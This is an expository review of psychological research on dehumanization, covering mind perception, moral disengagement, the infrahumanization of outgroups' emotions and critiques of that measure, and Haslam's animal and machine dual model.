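# Dehumanization: how people deny mind and feeling to others, and what this means for humans and machines

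## What dehumanization means and how moral concern is measured

Dehumanization is seeing or treating a person or group as less than fully human. Psychologists study it mostly as a habit of perception. They examine which emotions, traits and mental capacities people attribute to others, which they deny them, and whether this harms those being perceived. Scholars first used the idea to explain genocide and wartime massacres. Since about 2000, psychologists have also looked for it in less violent settings. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* (Vaes, Dapor and colleagues, 2026) includes doctor-patient relations and people's interactions with AI among these settings.

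Medicine offers an everyday example. A surgeon who refers to "the gallbladder in room six" knows that the patient is a person. But during the ward round, she thinks about the organ and not about how much the patient dreads the operation.

In *The Ascent of Man*, Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues (2015) quote an extreme example from a radio broadcast before the 1994 genocide in Rwanda: "You have to kill the Tutsis, they're cockroaches." Haslam (2006) finds the same imagery in the Holocaust and the Balkan wars, where ideologues likened the victims to vermin before the violence and the perpetrators dehumanized them again during it.

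Researchers provisionally apply the word "dehumanization" to both the surgeon and the broadcaster because each withholds something they would grant to someone they saw as fully human. The two cases differ in degree, in openness and in how aware the person is of doing it. Writers often treat these three differences as one, which causes much confusion.

### Degree, openness and awareness

Absolute dehumanization means denying someone's humanity outright. Relative dehumanization means seeing them as less human than someone else, or as less human than the same person in another setting. Some theorists, including the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, have defined dehumanization as absolute, so that people either grant others a human essence or deny it. Vaes and colleagues take the view, now common among psychologists, that it comes in degrees and that people can still see some human qualities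 in those they dehumanize. This view can fit even the worst historical cases. *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* (Landry, Ghezae and colleagues, 2025) points out that devout Nazis accepted that Jews were biologically *Homo sapiens* but still believed that they lacked moral qualities essential to being "truly" human.

Most of the numbers in this literature are gaps between the rating a participant gives to an ingroup (a group the participant belongs to) and the rating the same participant gives to an outgroup (one the participant does not belong to). A gap can appear even when both ratings are high. It can also appear because the participant inflated the ingroup's rating without lowering the outgroup's, which is different from thinking of the outgroup as less than human.

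Landry and colleagues call dehumanization blatant if a lay observer would readily recognize that the perceiver sees the target as less than fully human, as when someone calls people cockroaches. Subtle dehumanization would not be apparent to someone reading one participant's answers, so researchers have to infer it from a pattern. For example, participants may attribute fewer complex emotions, such as remorse, to an outgroup than to their ingroup, which researchers call infrahumanization. They may also rate the outgroup lower on traits like civility or warmth.

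Dehumanization is explicit when people know that they are evaluating the target and implicit when they do not. Researchers mostly measure implicit dehumanization with timed sorting tasks, especially the Implicit Association Test, in which they infer a mental association from how quickly a person can pair two categories.

Kteily and colleagues, following Haslam, treat the distinction between explicit and implicit dehumanization as independent of the one between blatant and subtle. In one sorting task, participants paired ingroup names with words like "citizen" faster and more accurately than outgroup names, and the reverse held for words like "creature". This task is implicit because participants don't state a belief, but its content is blatant because it contrasts humans with animals. A sorting task built on complex emotions is both implicit and subtle. The common questionnaires on emotions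 and traits lie somewhere between explicit and implicit, since participants know that they are rating a group but can't easily tell what the rating is for. The Ascent scale is both explicit and blatant, because it shows a picture of human evolution and asks people outright how "evolved" a group is. Even so, the answers may be relative, since a participant can place a group just slightly below their own.

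An implicit association does not establish a conscious belief. In a study that Kteily and colleagues describe, Australians implicitly associated pictures of indigenous people with words for animals and immaturity. The researchers who ran it cautioned that their participants may not have consciously believed that indigenous people were less human, as early colonialists openly did. A headline that Australians "see indigenous people as animals" would therefore overstate the finding.

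### The minds people see in others

Much of what people count as human is mental, such as thinking, feeling, wanting and choosing. It therefore helps to know how people judge minds, including nonhuman ones. The standard source on this is *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which reports an online survey.

The three psychologists showed respondents thirteen characters, each with a picture and a short description. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old infant, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, an adult man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a woman who had recently died, God, and Kismet, a "sociable" robot that responded to people with gaze, facial expressions and babbling sounds. In each survey, the respondent compared all 78 pairs of characters on one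 of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans. For each pair, the respondent marked on a five-point scale which character was more capable, for example whether the girl was more or less able to feel pain than the chimpanzee. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys.

The researchers then averaged each character's ratings on each capacity and looked at which capacities rose and fell together across the thirteen characters. They used principal components analysis, a method for finding the few underlying dimensions that best reproduce a set of correlations, and found two. The first, which they named experience, covered hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, rage, desire, personality, consciousness, pride, embarrassment and joy. The second, agency, covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. Together they accounted for 97%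 of the variance in the ratings.

Experience alone accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%, so a single scale from no mind to full mind would already describe them quite well. The two dimensions also overlap. The capacities at the extremes define them, but much of mental life falls in between. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007) reports factor loadings, which express how closely each capacity goes with each dimension. Hunger loads at 0.97 on experience and 0.15 on agency, and self-control shows almost exactly the reverse. But consciousness loads at 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency, and thought at 0.68 and 0.73.

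According to Harvard Gazette's *What does it mean to have a mind?* (2007), respondents rated themselves and other normal adults highest on both agency and experience, and gave the dead woman neither. They saw the infant as high in experience and low in agency, and God as high in agency and low in experience. The fetus and the man in a vegetative state got little agency and a moderate amount of experience, which Kurt Gray and his co-authors took as a sign that people disagree about whether such beings feel anything. Kteily and colleagues read the result as showing that only human beings received both capacities in full, so the frog, the dog, the chimpanzee and the robot each fell short on at least one.

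### Protection and responsibility

The two dimensions matter for dehumanization because they are connected with moral judgment. Gray and colleagues ran six further surveys on the same characters. In one, respondents imagined that both characters in a pair had caused a person's death and judged which deserved more punishment. In another, they imagined having to harm one of the two and judged which one would be more painful for them to harm.

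| Judgment | Correlation with agency | Correlation with experience |
|---|---|---|
| Deserves punishment for causing a death | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Would be painful to harm | 0.26 | 0.85 |

A being that cannot feel has no suffering to be protected from, and there is little basis for blaming a being that cannot plan, restrain itself or tell right from wrong, however much damage it has done. Gray and colleagues connect this split with Aristotle's distinction between moral agents, who can do right or wrong, and moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. Kurt Gray gave the Harvard Gazette two examples. People who think that a man in a vegetative state still has feelings find it wrong to end his life support, and courts accept insanity as a defence because they doubt the defendant's agency.

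The effect of dehumanization therefore depends on which part of a mind the perceiver denies. People who think a group feels little have less reason to spare it pain, and by the same reasoning, those who think it lacks self-control should blame it less. But propagandists who call their enemies beasts don't want them treated leniently, so likening people to animals probably involves more than denying them agency.

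Each correlation is based on only thirteen data points, one per character, so even those that look very strong are imprecise. By the usual approximation, an observed correlation of 0.85 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.56 to 0.95, and one of 0.26 with anything from clearly negative to about 0.7. The respondents were volunteers who had found the survey through psychology websites, and 78% of them were white and 70% Christian. The characters ranged from a frog to God, so the survey can't show whether the much smaller differences that people perceive between human groups have the same moral consequences.

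Respondents also differed somewhat in their ratings. Those with stronger religious beliefs saw less agency in the chimpanzee, the dog, the girl and the woman, and more in God. Republicans saw less agency in the robot than Democrats did. The researchers tested 234 such differences and found 23 statistically significant, roughly twice as many as chance alone would produce at the conventional threshold.

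### Where the idea came from

The scholars who founded this field wanted to know how ordinary people bring themselves to take part in mass killing. In 1973 the social psychologist Herbert Kelman argued that seeing someone as human means granting them identity, as an individual who can make choices, and community, as a member of a network of people who care for one another. Perpetrators who deny their victims both no longer feel the compassion that would normally hold them back. In 1990 Susan Opotow developed the related idea of moral exclusion, in which people place others outside the boundary of ethical consideration. People inside the boundary then see no moral question in harm to those outside it.

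The psychologist Albert Bandura made dehumanization part of a wider theory of how people get around their own moral standards. He held that people normally refrain from cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, describes several ways people avoid this self-condemnation. They can justify the act as serving a higher purpose, give it a harmless name, pass responsibility to a superior or spread it across a group, ignore the results, or blame the victim. They can also dehumanize the victim, which removes the sense of likeness that makes another person's pain distressing to watch. Bandura repeats an exchange recorded by Primo Levi, the writer and Auschwitz survivor. Someone asked a Nazi camp commandant why the guards had gone to such lengths to degrade people they were going to kill anyway. The commandant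 answered that the degradation made the work less of a burden for those who operated the gas chambers.

Testimony like this is hard to dismiss, but it comes only from massacres that happened, so we cannot use it to estimate how often people talk about others in the same way and never act on it. Kteily and colleagues describe the early work as mostly theoretical. Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson published the period's most cited experiment in 1975.

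Their participants acted as supervisors who could punish a group of problem solvers for poor performance with electric shocks, choosing the intensity themselves. Beforehand, the experimenters described the problem solvers in humane, animal-like or neutral terms. They also varied whether each supervisor set the shock alone or as part of a group decision, and whether punishment improved the problem solvers' work. Each supervisor had ten occasions to punish. No one received a shock, but the supervisors did not know this.

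Supervisors punished the people described as animal-like more severely than those described in humane terms, and much more severely still when the supervisors shared responsibility for the punishment. Bandura reports that supervisors were still unwilling to punish the humanized group harshly when shocks reliably improved performance. When shocks mostly failed, supervisors punishing the dehumanized group escalated steeply, as if the failure were further proof of guilt. The supervisors' statements about their role also fit the theory. Those who decided alone about humanized people all disavowed punishment, while those who punished dehumanized people collectively often justified it.

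Unlike in testimony, the description here cannot have been an excuse that the supervisors made up afterwards, because the experimenters supplied it beforehand. But calling people animals also insults them. The supervisors may have given stronger shocks because they thought of the group as less human or simply because they had learned to dislike it, and the shock levels would look the same either way.

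### What stands in for moral concern

Moral concern means giving weight to another's interests. Researchers can't observe that weight directly, so they use indirect measures, which vary a lot in how close they are to actual behavior.

Imagined dilemmas like those in the mind survey are the measures furthest from how people actually treat others. Forgiveness ratings are only slightly closer, because participants can report how far they forgive an outgroup for past wrongs without giving anything up or ever meeting one of its members.

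Studies often measure punishment by asking for opinions about policy. Kteily and colleagues cite a study in which Palestinians and Jewish Israelis who saw the other side as machine-like favoured punitive justice over forms that emphasize shared values and forgiveness. Such opinions can influence votes, but the participants don't punish anyone. The participants who acted as supervisors in Bandura's experiment believed they would hurt someone within seconds, which is much closer to actual conduct. Two studies can therefore both report an effect on "punishment" while measuring very different things.

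Studies usually measure helping by how willing people say they are to help. For instance, Italians who denied certain human traits to Haitian earthquake victims said they were less willing to help them. After Hurricane Katrina, researchers asked people whether they had actually volunteered, though this is still self-report. In 2015, Kteily and colleagues knew of no other study in which infrahumanization predicted behaviour or even intentions to act.

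Most studies of blatant dehumanization measure support for violence. Participants rate how far they endorse, for example, torture or retaliation after a terrorist attack. Landry and colleagues pooled 88 sources with 128,022 participants, and the outcome throughout was support. They call this a key limitation because attitudes do not always predict behaviour. Support still matters somewhat in itself, since governments that go to war or torture prisoners often rely on public consent.

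A smaller set of experiments measures behaviour. In the two reported in *Denying Humanness to Others*, playing a violent video game led people to dehumanize others, which in turn led to aggressive behaviour. Webber (2014) measured people's willingness to kill insects. Participants volunteered more readily to kill insects described in dehumanizing terms than insects described as human-like or in neutral terms, and they killed more and felt less guilt. Killing is a much more direct measure of harm than a questionnaire, but insects have no human status to lose, and most people will kill one with little persuasion. Because experimenters cannot stage lethal violence between human groups, Landry and colleagues suggest studying archival records of violence that people actually committed.

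## Infrahumanization: reserving complex emotions for one's own group

In 2000, psychologists working with Jacques-Philippe Leyens at the University of Louvain in Belgium proposed that people can unknowingly see an outgroup as less human without comparing it to animals. They may readily accept that its members feel fear, anger and pleasure, which animals also seem to feel, but associate hope, remorse and nostalgia more with their own group. According to Giner-Sorolla, Martínez and colleagues (2023) in *Emotions as constituents, predictors and outcomes of dehumanization*, the researchers chose the word "infrahumanization" to distinguish this from excluding a group from humanity altogether.

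### The premises

Leyens, Paladino and colleagues (2000), in *The emotional side of prejudice*, start from the observation that people favour their ingroup. People also tend to treat each social group as if it had an essence, a hidden nature that its members share and that explains how they look and behave. People who do both will think their ingroup's essence is superior. Since they regard the human essence as the best, they will reserve more of it for their own group.

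Leyens and colleagues took intelligence, language and certain emotions to be the marks of this human essence. They concentrated on emotions because other researchers had already studied the role of intelligence and language in racism. French and other Romance languages distinguish two kinds of emotion. An *émotion* is a quick reaction to something that happens, such as rage or fright. A *sentiment*, such as admiration or contempt, lasts longer and involves thought, memory and morality. Psychologists writing in English call them primary and secondary emotions.

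The theory depends only on what ordinary people believe about these emotions, so evidence that dogs feel remorse would not undermine it. In *Dimensions of "uniquely" and "non-uniquely" human emotions* (Demoulin, Leyens and colleagues, 2004), participants saw secondary emotions as uniquely human. They also thought these emotions were harder to see from outside, lasted longer, were more closely tied to morality, required more thought and developed later in life. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues point out that this makes the measure ambiguous, because someone who attributes fewer secondary emotions to an outgroup may see it as immature or immoral but still fully human.

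Another possible explanation is that people attribute hope and compassion to their own group simply because they like the group and these emotions are pleasant. Leyens and colleagues therefore predicted that people would also attribute more of the unpleasant secondary emotions, such as guilt and remorse, to their ingroup. If the effect were only a preference for pleasant words, they wrote in 2001, "it would lose its interest and originality".

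### How researchers compute the score

In most studies, participants read a list of emotions and choose the ones they consider typical of a group, or rate how strongly its members feel each one. In an invented example, a participant called Ana reads a list of twelve emotions and ticks those she considers typical of her own group, then those she considers typical of a neighbouring group.

| Emotions on the list | Ticks for own group | Ticks for neighbours |
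|---|---|---|
| Pleasant secondary: hope, compassion, optimism | 2 | 1 |
| Unpleasant secondary: remorse, guilt, melancholy | 2 | 1 |
| Pleasant primary: joy, pleasure, surprise | 2 | 1 |
| Unpleasant primary: fear, anger, rage | 1 | 2 |
| All secondary minus all primary | 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

For each group, we subtract the primary emotions from the secondary ones, as Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?*, do with average ratings. The infrahumanization score is the ingroup's result minus the outgroup's:

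(4 − 3) − (2 − 3) = 2

A score of zero would mean that Ana treats the two groups alike, and a negative score that she reserves secondary emotions for the neighbours. Subtracting the primary emotions corrects for any general tendency to tick more words for one group. Ana meets Leyens's condition because she gives her own group one more pleasant secondary emotion and one more unpleasant one. She still thinks her neighbours feel hope and remorse. In many studies each participant judges only one group, so researchers can't score individuals and can only compare averages.

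### The first studies

*Psychological essentialism and the differential attribution of uniquely human emotions* (Paladino, Vaes, Leyens and others, 2001) reported the first tests, conducted among students from the Canary Islands and mainland Spain. Each student picked the words that best described either the ingroup or the outgroup. When the list contained only pleasant emotions, students picked more secondary emotions for their ingroup and more primary ones for the outgroup. The researchers then added unpleasant emotions, including melancholy and resignation. Students again attributed more secondary emotions to their ingroup, both pleasant and unpleasant, but attributed primary emotions equally to both groups.

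The islanders had lower status than the mainlanders and showed the same bias, so the bias can't just be a way for dominant groups to justify their position. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues describe a study that found it in children as young as six. The children judged how their own side and the other side would react to the results of national football matches, and reserved secondary emotions for their own side.

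A timed sorting task gives people much less time to think about how their answers look than picking words from a list does. Paladino, Leyens and colleagues (2002), in *Differential Association of Uniquely and Non Uniquely Human Emotions*, ran four experiments with the Implicit Association Test. Participants more readily paired ingroup names with secondary emotions and outgroup names with primary emotions than the reverse. The outgroup names were North African in three of the experiments. In the other, French-speaking Belgians sorted the names of French and Dutch speakers. Only one of the four experiments used unpleasant emotions.

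Giner-Sorolla and colleagues cautiously conclude that visibility alone can't explain why people attribute more secondary emotions to their own group. If these emotions are hard to see from outside, people may know more about those of the people around them. But if familiarity were the cause, people should attribute the most secondary emotions to themselves, whose feelings they know best, and more to well-known outgroups than to obscure ones. Cortes and others tested this in 2005 by asking participants about themselves, their ingroup or an outgroup, and in one study about several outgroups of varying familiarity. The data did not support the familiarity explanation.

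### Helping, and guilt over past harm

Some experiments suggest that infrahumanization affects how people treat each other. *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?* (Brennan, Enock and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by Vaes and others in the early 2000s in which participants responded more helpfully to a stranger who expressed disappointment than to one who expressed anger. But according to Giner-Sorolla and colleagues' summary of this work, expressing a secondary emotion, such as disappointment, only brought better treatment when the speaker belonged to the participant's ingroup. These results are closer to actual behaviour than most in the field, though an angry stranger is also more threatening than a disappointed one, and ordinary favouritism could explain why only ingroup members benefited.

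After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Cuddy and others asked people how strongly survivors of their own race and of another race felt secondary emotions such as grief, mourning and remorse, as well as pain, panic and rage. The fewer secondary emotions participants attributed to survivors of the other race, the less willing they were to help those survivors. This is a correlation, and people who already cared about the survivors may also have been quicker to imagine their grief.

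Infrahumanization may also follow harm instead of causing it. People who learn that their group has done something terrible can feel less guilty if they think of the victims as less human. In 2006, Castano and Giner-Sorolla had participants read about the deaths of a large number of extraterrestrials, for which humans either were or were not responsible. Participants then rated how much the aliens felt each of 59 emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with earlier data on how uniquely human each emotion seems. Participants who felt responsible attributed fewer uniquely human emotions to the aliens. The researchers found broadly the same result with British participants judging Indigenous Australians and with Americans of European descent judging Native Americans. Čehajić and others later reported the same pattern among Serbs they had reminded of the genocide of Bosnian Muslims.

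Brennan and colleagues find this evidence weaker than its reputation suggests. Several samples were small groups of students, and in three of the studies the crucial statistical test was not significant. They ran three preregistered studies themselves, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting any data. In one, 252 British adults read about life in Lagos, Nigeria. One group read that climate change was harming the city's residents and that people in the UK shared the responsibility. Another read that multinational oil companies were to blame for the same harm, and a third read nothing about harm. All then rated the residents on the sixteen emotions from the Serbian study. The researchers also studied attitudes to people working in exploitative conditions for the fast fashion industry.

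Participants felt more responsible when the text blamed people like them, but they did not attribute fewer uniquely human emotions to the victims. They thought that people who had suffered harm felt more unpleasant emotions of every kind. Infrahumanization might still follow atrocities, since buying cheap clothes probably causes less guilt than a massacre, but we can no longer assume that it is a normal response to guilt.

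### Unpleasant emotions and unkind ones

The most serious challenge to the theory concerns the words on the lists. Leyens and his co-authors made sure to include unpleasant secondary emotions. Enock, Tipper and Over (2021), in *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution*, argue that this was the wrong precaution, because an emotion can be unpleasant to feel and still reflect well on the person who feels it. Remorse hurts, but we think better of a wrongdoer who feels it than of one who doesn't, so saying that our own group feels more remorse is a compliment.

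The three psychologists asked 60 people to rate each of 54 emotions from 0 to 100 on how uniquely human it is, how pleasant it feels, and how kind someone who often feels it is likely to be.

| Emotion | Uniquely human | Pleasant to feel | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remorse | 75.6 | 33.5 | 52.5 |
| Melancholy | 76.5 | 34.8 | 47.6 |
| Contempt | 76.9 | 31.1 | 33.8 |
| Arrogance | 79.9 | 24.2 | 20.9 |
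| Anger | 57.2 | 17.8 | 22.7 |

Remorse and contempt are almost equally human and almost equally unpleasant, but people consider contempt much less kind. A researcher who balances a list for pleasantness could use either word. If most researchers choose remorse, the secondary emotions on their lists will be kinder than the primary ones, which usually include anger or rage.

Ana may have no opinion on how human her neighbours are and just think less well of them. That would explain why she gives them anger and rage, and gives her own group more of the joy and pleasure. These choices cancel out among the primary emotions, so both groups get three. But the secondary list contains no unkind emotions, so her neighbours can only get fewer of those than her own group.

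Now suppose that we add contempt and arrogance to the secondary emotions, so that both lists contain two antisocial emotions. Ana ticks both new words for the neighbours and neither for her own group, which brings the neighbours' secondary emotions up from two to four:

(4 − 3) − (4 − 3) = 0

Her opinion of the neighbours has not changed and is certainly no kinder, but the infrahumanization has disappeared.

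### The thirteen experiments

Enock and colleagues tested this reasoning in thirteen preregistered experiments with 1,690 people, 130 in each. They first tried to reproduce the original effect with six outgroups: Muslims (rated by Christians), convicted criminals, child molesters, opponents of vaccination, people who ignored social distancing during the first Covid lockdown, and climate change deniers. Participants rated how strongly each group felt sixteen emotions. The unpleasant secondary emotions were disillusion, regret, melancholy and remorse.

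The effect broadly reappeared, but the replication was less solid than it first looks. Participants thought that Muslims, child molesters, people who ignored distancing and climate change deniers felt fewer uniquely human emotions than the ingroup, whether pleasant or unpleasant. But they also attributed fewer of some shared emotions to these groups. If we compute the difference score from the published averages, it is positive for four of the six outgroups but negative for criminals and people who ignored distancing.

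In six further experiments with new participants, the researchers replaced the unpleasant secondary emotions with arrogance, schadenfreude, contempt and scorn. According to the earlier ratings, these were just as unpleasant to feel as the old ones but much less kind. The primary emotions now included hostility, irritation, anger and disgust. A final experiment used groups with no history. Participants estimated numbers of dots on a screen, and the researchers then labelled them "spatial-estimators" or "object-estimators" regardless of how they did. The table gives the average ratings for uniquely human emotions in these seven experiments.

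| Outgroup | Prosocial: ingroup | Prosocial: outgroup | Antisocial: ingroup | Antisocial: outgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims | 71.9 | 66.0 | 45.6 | 53.2 |
| Convicted criminals | 69.4 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 62.0 |
| Child molesters | 64.7 | 37.3 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| Opponents of vaccination | 66.1 | 51.2 | 47.2 | 64.2 |
| People ignoring social distancing | 62.6 | 39.8 | 32.3 | 63.5 |
| Climate change deniers | 58.4 | 51.2 | 46.4 | 63.4 |
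| Other type of dot estimator | 63.1 | 56.0 | 44.6 | 50.0 |

Participants attributed fewer prosocial human emotions and more antisocial ones to every outgroup than to their own group. They did not withhold uniquely human emotions from the outgroup significantly more than shared ones in any experiment, and they attributed more uniquely human emotions overall to climate change deniers and people who ignored distancing than to their own group. Enock and colleagues conclude that ingroup preference and stereotypes explain the results better than infrahumanization does, a view they call the social preference account. Enock, Tipper and Over, with another colleague, have made the same case against research on human traits.

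Pleasantness and kindness are distinct, although people's ratings of them are closely correlated. The results changed when Enock and colleagues altered kindness and held pleasantness constant. When someone objected during peer review that such a close correlation makes the two the same thing, Enock and colleagues answered that height and weight are also closely correlated but are different things.

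The choice of outgroups is a better reason for caution. Apart from Muslims, the real outgroups consisted of people who had done or believed something the participants disapproved of, and thinking that child molesters lack tenderness is hardly a bias. The results for the dot estimators partly address this concern, though the differences there were only five to seven points. Enock and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test groups based on race, nationality or gender, and that people might not attribute contempt to a low-status group such as the homeless, because contempt implies looking down on someone. They did not use timed sorting tasks, which they consider hard to interpret. A person who quickly pairs immigrants with anger may either believe that immigrants are angry or feel angry with them.

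### How far the problem reaches

Earlier studies used different word lists, so it was unclear how many had this flaw. Bunce and colleagues collected the emotion words from 152 studies in 84 papers and had 600 people rate 250 emotions, with 200 people rating humanness, 200 kindness and 200 pleasantness. The secondary emotions were rated kinder than the primary ones in 121 of the studies (80%), including 21 of the 22 studies in the ten most cited papers. The primary emotions were rated kinder in 25 studies, and only six had matched lists.

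Their criterion was fairly strict. If a study had separate lists of pleasant and unpleasant emotions, they counted it as flawed when either list showed a significant difference. But the average difference in kindness was substantial, at about two-fifths of the difference in humanness the researchers had intended. Across all 250 words, the more uniquely human emotions were very slightly less kind, so the imbalance came from the words that researchers chose.

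Bunce and colleagues tested whether the imbalance changes results by asking 140 right-wing British Christians to rate Christians and Muslims on two published word lists, the worst and best matched of those they had examined.

| Average rating | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-matched list: secondary | 70.2 | 60.6 |
| Worst-matched list: primary | 63.9 | 63.2 |
| Best-matched list: secondary | 66.7 | 62.1 |
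| Best-matched list: primary | 65.7 | 61.4 |

The infrahumanization score is 8.9 points with the badly matched words and 0.4 with the well-matched ones. The same people rated the same two groups on both lists, so only the words can account for the difference. Participants still showed a bias on the matched list. They thought that Muslims felt emotions about four points less strongly than Christians did, whether or not people think of those emotions as human.

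The flaw also affects studies that connect the score with moral concern. Bunce and colleagues found it in the emotion lists that Vaes and Cuddy used, and in two studies of forgiveness in Northern Ireland by Tam and others. Tam's unpleasant primary emotions included anger and fury, while the unpleasant secondary ones included guilt, shame and melancholy. Someone who thinks badly of the other community will attribute fury to it more readily than guilt, and will probably be less willing to forgive it, whatever they think of its humanity. In 2022, Enock and Over re-examined the link with helping. Once they controlled for how kind the emotions were, attributing secondary emotions was no longer related to prosocial behaviour.

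Some researchers who work with the measure have partly accepted the criticism. Giner-Sorolla, who had helped to establish the link with collective guilt, writes with colleagues that the newer findings suggest that biases in attributing emotions reflect how moral or desirable people judge a group to be, more than how human. Vaes disagrees, and argued in 2023 that more studies have separated dehumanization from prejudice than the critics admit.

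### When the effect does not appear

Leyens never claimed that everyone infrahumanizes every outgroup. In *Emotional prejudice, essentialism, and nationalism*, a lecture with Leyens and others, Vaes (2003) notes that the effect disappears when people think of an outgroup member as an individual, for example after learning the person's full name or taking their perspective. It can also disappear when two groups belong to a larger one. Men and women from different university departments reserved secondary emotions for their own sex, but male and female classmates did not.

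People sometimes attribute emotions to a group because of its circumstances. They may assume that a disadvantaged group feels shame and resentment, which are secondary emotions, and Giner-Sorolla and colleagues suspect that this explains some failures to find infrahumanization. Stereotypes also interfere. Because people think of women as emotional, a questionnaire may appear to show that they see women as more human than men. Romero (2023) had students map emotions for themselves, for other students and for homeless people. The maps for homeless people differed from those the students made for themselves, but the students attributed primary and secondary emotions to all groups alike.

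Groups of equal status that get on well are a harder test for the theory. In *The Attribution of Primary and Secondary Emotions*, Rohmann, Niedenthal and colleagues (2009) asked 169 people in parks, cafés and railway stations in France and Germany to choose ten to twelve words that described a typical French or German person. Participants chose about as many secondary emotions for the other nation as for their own, but more primary emotions for the other nation. Only those who identified strongly with their country tended to reserve secondary emotions for it, and this difference was not quite significant.

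The researchers then repeated the study with 423 psychology students, who first wrote down why they preferred living in their own country to living in the other, or in Europe to living in North America. This time the students attributed more secondary emotions to their own nation, whichever comparison they had made. Rohmann and colleagues suggest that comparing brought out the effect. That is plausible, but every student made a comparison, so there was no control group, and the students also differed from the people in the parks in age and education.

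The word list in this study is less open to Enock's objection than most. Contempt and indignation were two of its three unpleasant secondary emotions, while the unpleasant primary ones were fright, pain and sadness. A student who just wanted to flatter the ingroup could have attributed contempt to the other nation. The students still attributed more secondary emotions to their own nation, whether or not the emotions were pleasant. But the reported averages combine contempt with emotions such as hope and admiration, so we can't tell whether the students attributed contempt to their own nation as well.

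## Seeing people as animals or as machines

Infrahumanization researchers define humanness by comparison with animals, so they can detect only one way of denying it. A hospital patient who complains that the staff treated him like a number is describing another way. Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, wanted a theory that covered both. In *Dehumanization* (2006), he proposed that people use the word "human" in two senses and can deny others humanity in either one. Psychologists call this the dual model.

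Human uniqueness consists of the traits that people think separate humans from animals, such as civility and rationality. Human nature consists of the traits they think fundamental to humans, such as warmth and emotionality, whether or not animals share them. Haslam offers the comparison of wings, which are central to our idea of a bird but don't set birds apart, because bats and flies have them too. Curiosity may likewise be central to being human even though cats are also curious.

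### Two meanings of "human"

*More human than you* (Haslam and others, 2005) tested whether ordinary people make this distinction. Participants rated how far each of many personality traits was "exclusively or uniquely human", meaning that it did not apply to other species, and how far it was "an aspect of human nature". In all three studies, the traits' average ratings on the two questions were either unrelated or negatively correlated. If both questions had expressed the same idea, traits that scored high on one would also have scored high on the other.

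Participants considered traits like "analytical", "artistic", "conservative" and "absentminded" unique to humans, and traits like "curious", "passionate", "sociable" and "emotional" part of human nature. A trait can also be both or neither. According to In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?*, an article by Haslam's research group, people see imagination as both, politeness as unique to humans but not part of human nature, curiosity as the reverse, and timidity as neither.

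People also tend to think that human nature traits appear early in life, exist in every culture and are deep-seated. They think we acquire uniquely human traits through upbringing, so that some people and cultures have more of them than others. Haslam connected human uniqueness with the Enlightenment's respect for reason and cultivation, and human nature with the Romantics' respect for passion and imagination. He therefore doubted whether people who did not inherit Romantic ideas would separate the two senses of humanness as sharply.

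### What each form denies

Animalistic dehumanization means denying people uniquely human traits, and mechanistic dehumanization means denying them human nature traits.

| | Animalistic | Mechanistic |
|---|---|---|
| Perceivers deny | Refinement, civility, moral sensibility, higher thought | Emotion, warmth, openness, individual agency, depth |
| They see the person as | Coarse, childlike, amoral, driven by appetite | Cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable |
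| They liken the person to | An animal | A machine or an object |
| They tend to feel | Disgust and contempt | Indifference |
| They place the person | Below themselves | Far away from themselves |

Haslam inferred these feelings from historical examples and other psychologists' theories rather than measuring them. He cites work by Paul Rozin and others suggesting that death, excretion and sex disgust us because they remind us that we are animals. If so, thinking of other people as animals should provoke disgust too. Machines give us much less to be disgusted by. We would therefore expect animalistic dehumanization to accompany humiliation and cruelty, and mechanistic dehumanization to accompany neglect.

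The table also helps explain why calling people beasts doesn't excuse them. Haslam says people who deny others moral sensibility may see them either as having no moral code or as prone to breaking one. We would excuse a creature with no moral code, but a propagandist can present the enemy as choosing to break one.

Haslam also speculates that the two forms lead people to explain behaviour differently. Suppose a man shouts at a clerk. Someone who sees him as animal-like might say that he wanted attention, which attributes the shouting to a desire but leaves out his reasoning. Someone who sees him as machine-like might say that the heat set him off, which leaves out his intentions.

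The dual model doesn't require an outgroup. In the 2005 studies, students attributed more human nature traits to themselves than to the average student, but not more uniquely human ones. *Attributing and denying humanness to others* (Haslam, Loughnan and colleagues, 2008) reviews several studies with this result. Vanity can't fully explain it, because people also attribute more undesirable human nature traits to themselves than to the average person, according to In-Mind. One possible reason is that emotions are partly private, so we know our own better than anyone else's.

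### Comparisons with animals, robots and gods

If people liken others to animals and machines, they should mention the same two sets of traits when they describe actual animals and machines. Haslam's group asked people in Australia, China and Italy which mental capacities set humans apart from animals, robots and supernatural beings. In all three countries, participants believed animals lacked higher thought and refined emotion but had sharper senses than humans. They believed robots mainly lacked emotions and desires, and supernatural beings surpassed humans in thought and perception.

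The researchers concluded that, in all three cultures, human uniqueness separates humans from animals and human nature separates them from robots. This partly answers Haslam's doubt about the Romantic tradition, though three countries is a small sample. In a later comparison, 315 Australians, Italians and Chinese people differed in which characteristics they considered human and in how much weight they gave to each sense of humanness. The results on supernatural beings also suggest that the model may be incomplete. Demons have both intelligence and passion, yet Haslam mentions that people in ethnic conflicts call their enemies demons and satans as well as vermin.

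The two senses resemble agency and experience, the two dimensions that Gray and colleagues found in their survey of thirteen characters. In-Mind matches human uniqueness with agency because both include rationality, self-control and morality, and human nature with experience because both include emotion and desire. But the match is inexact in several ways.

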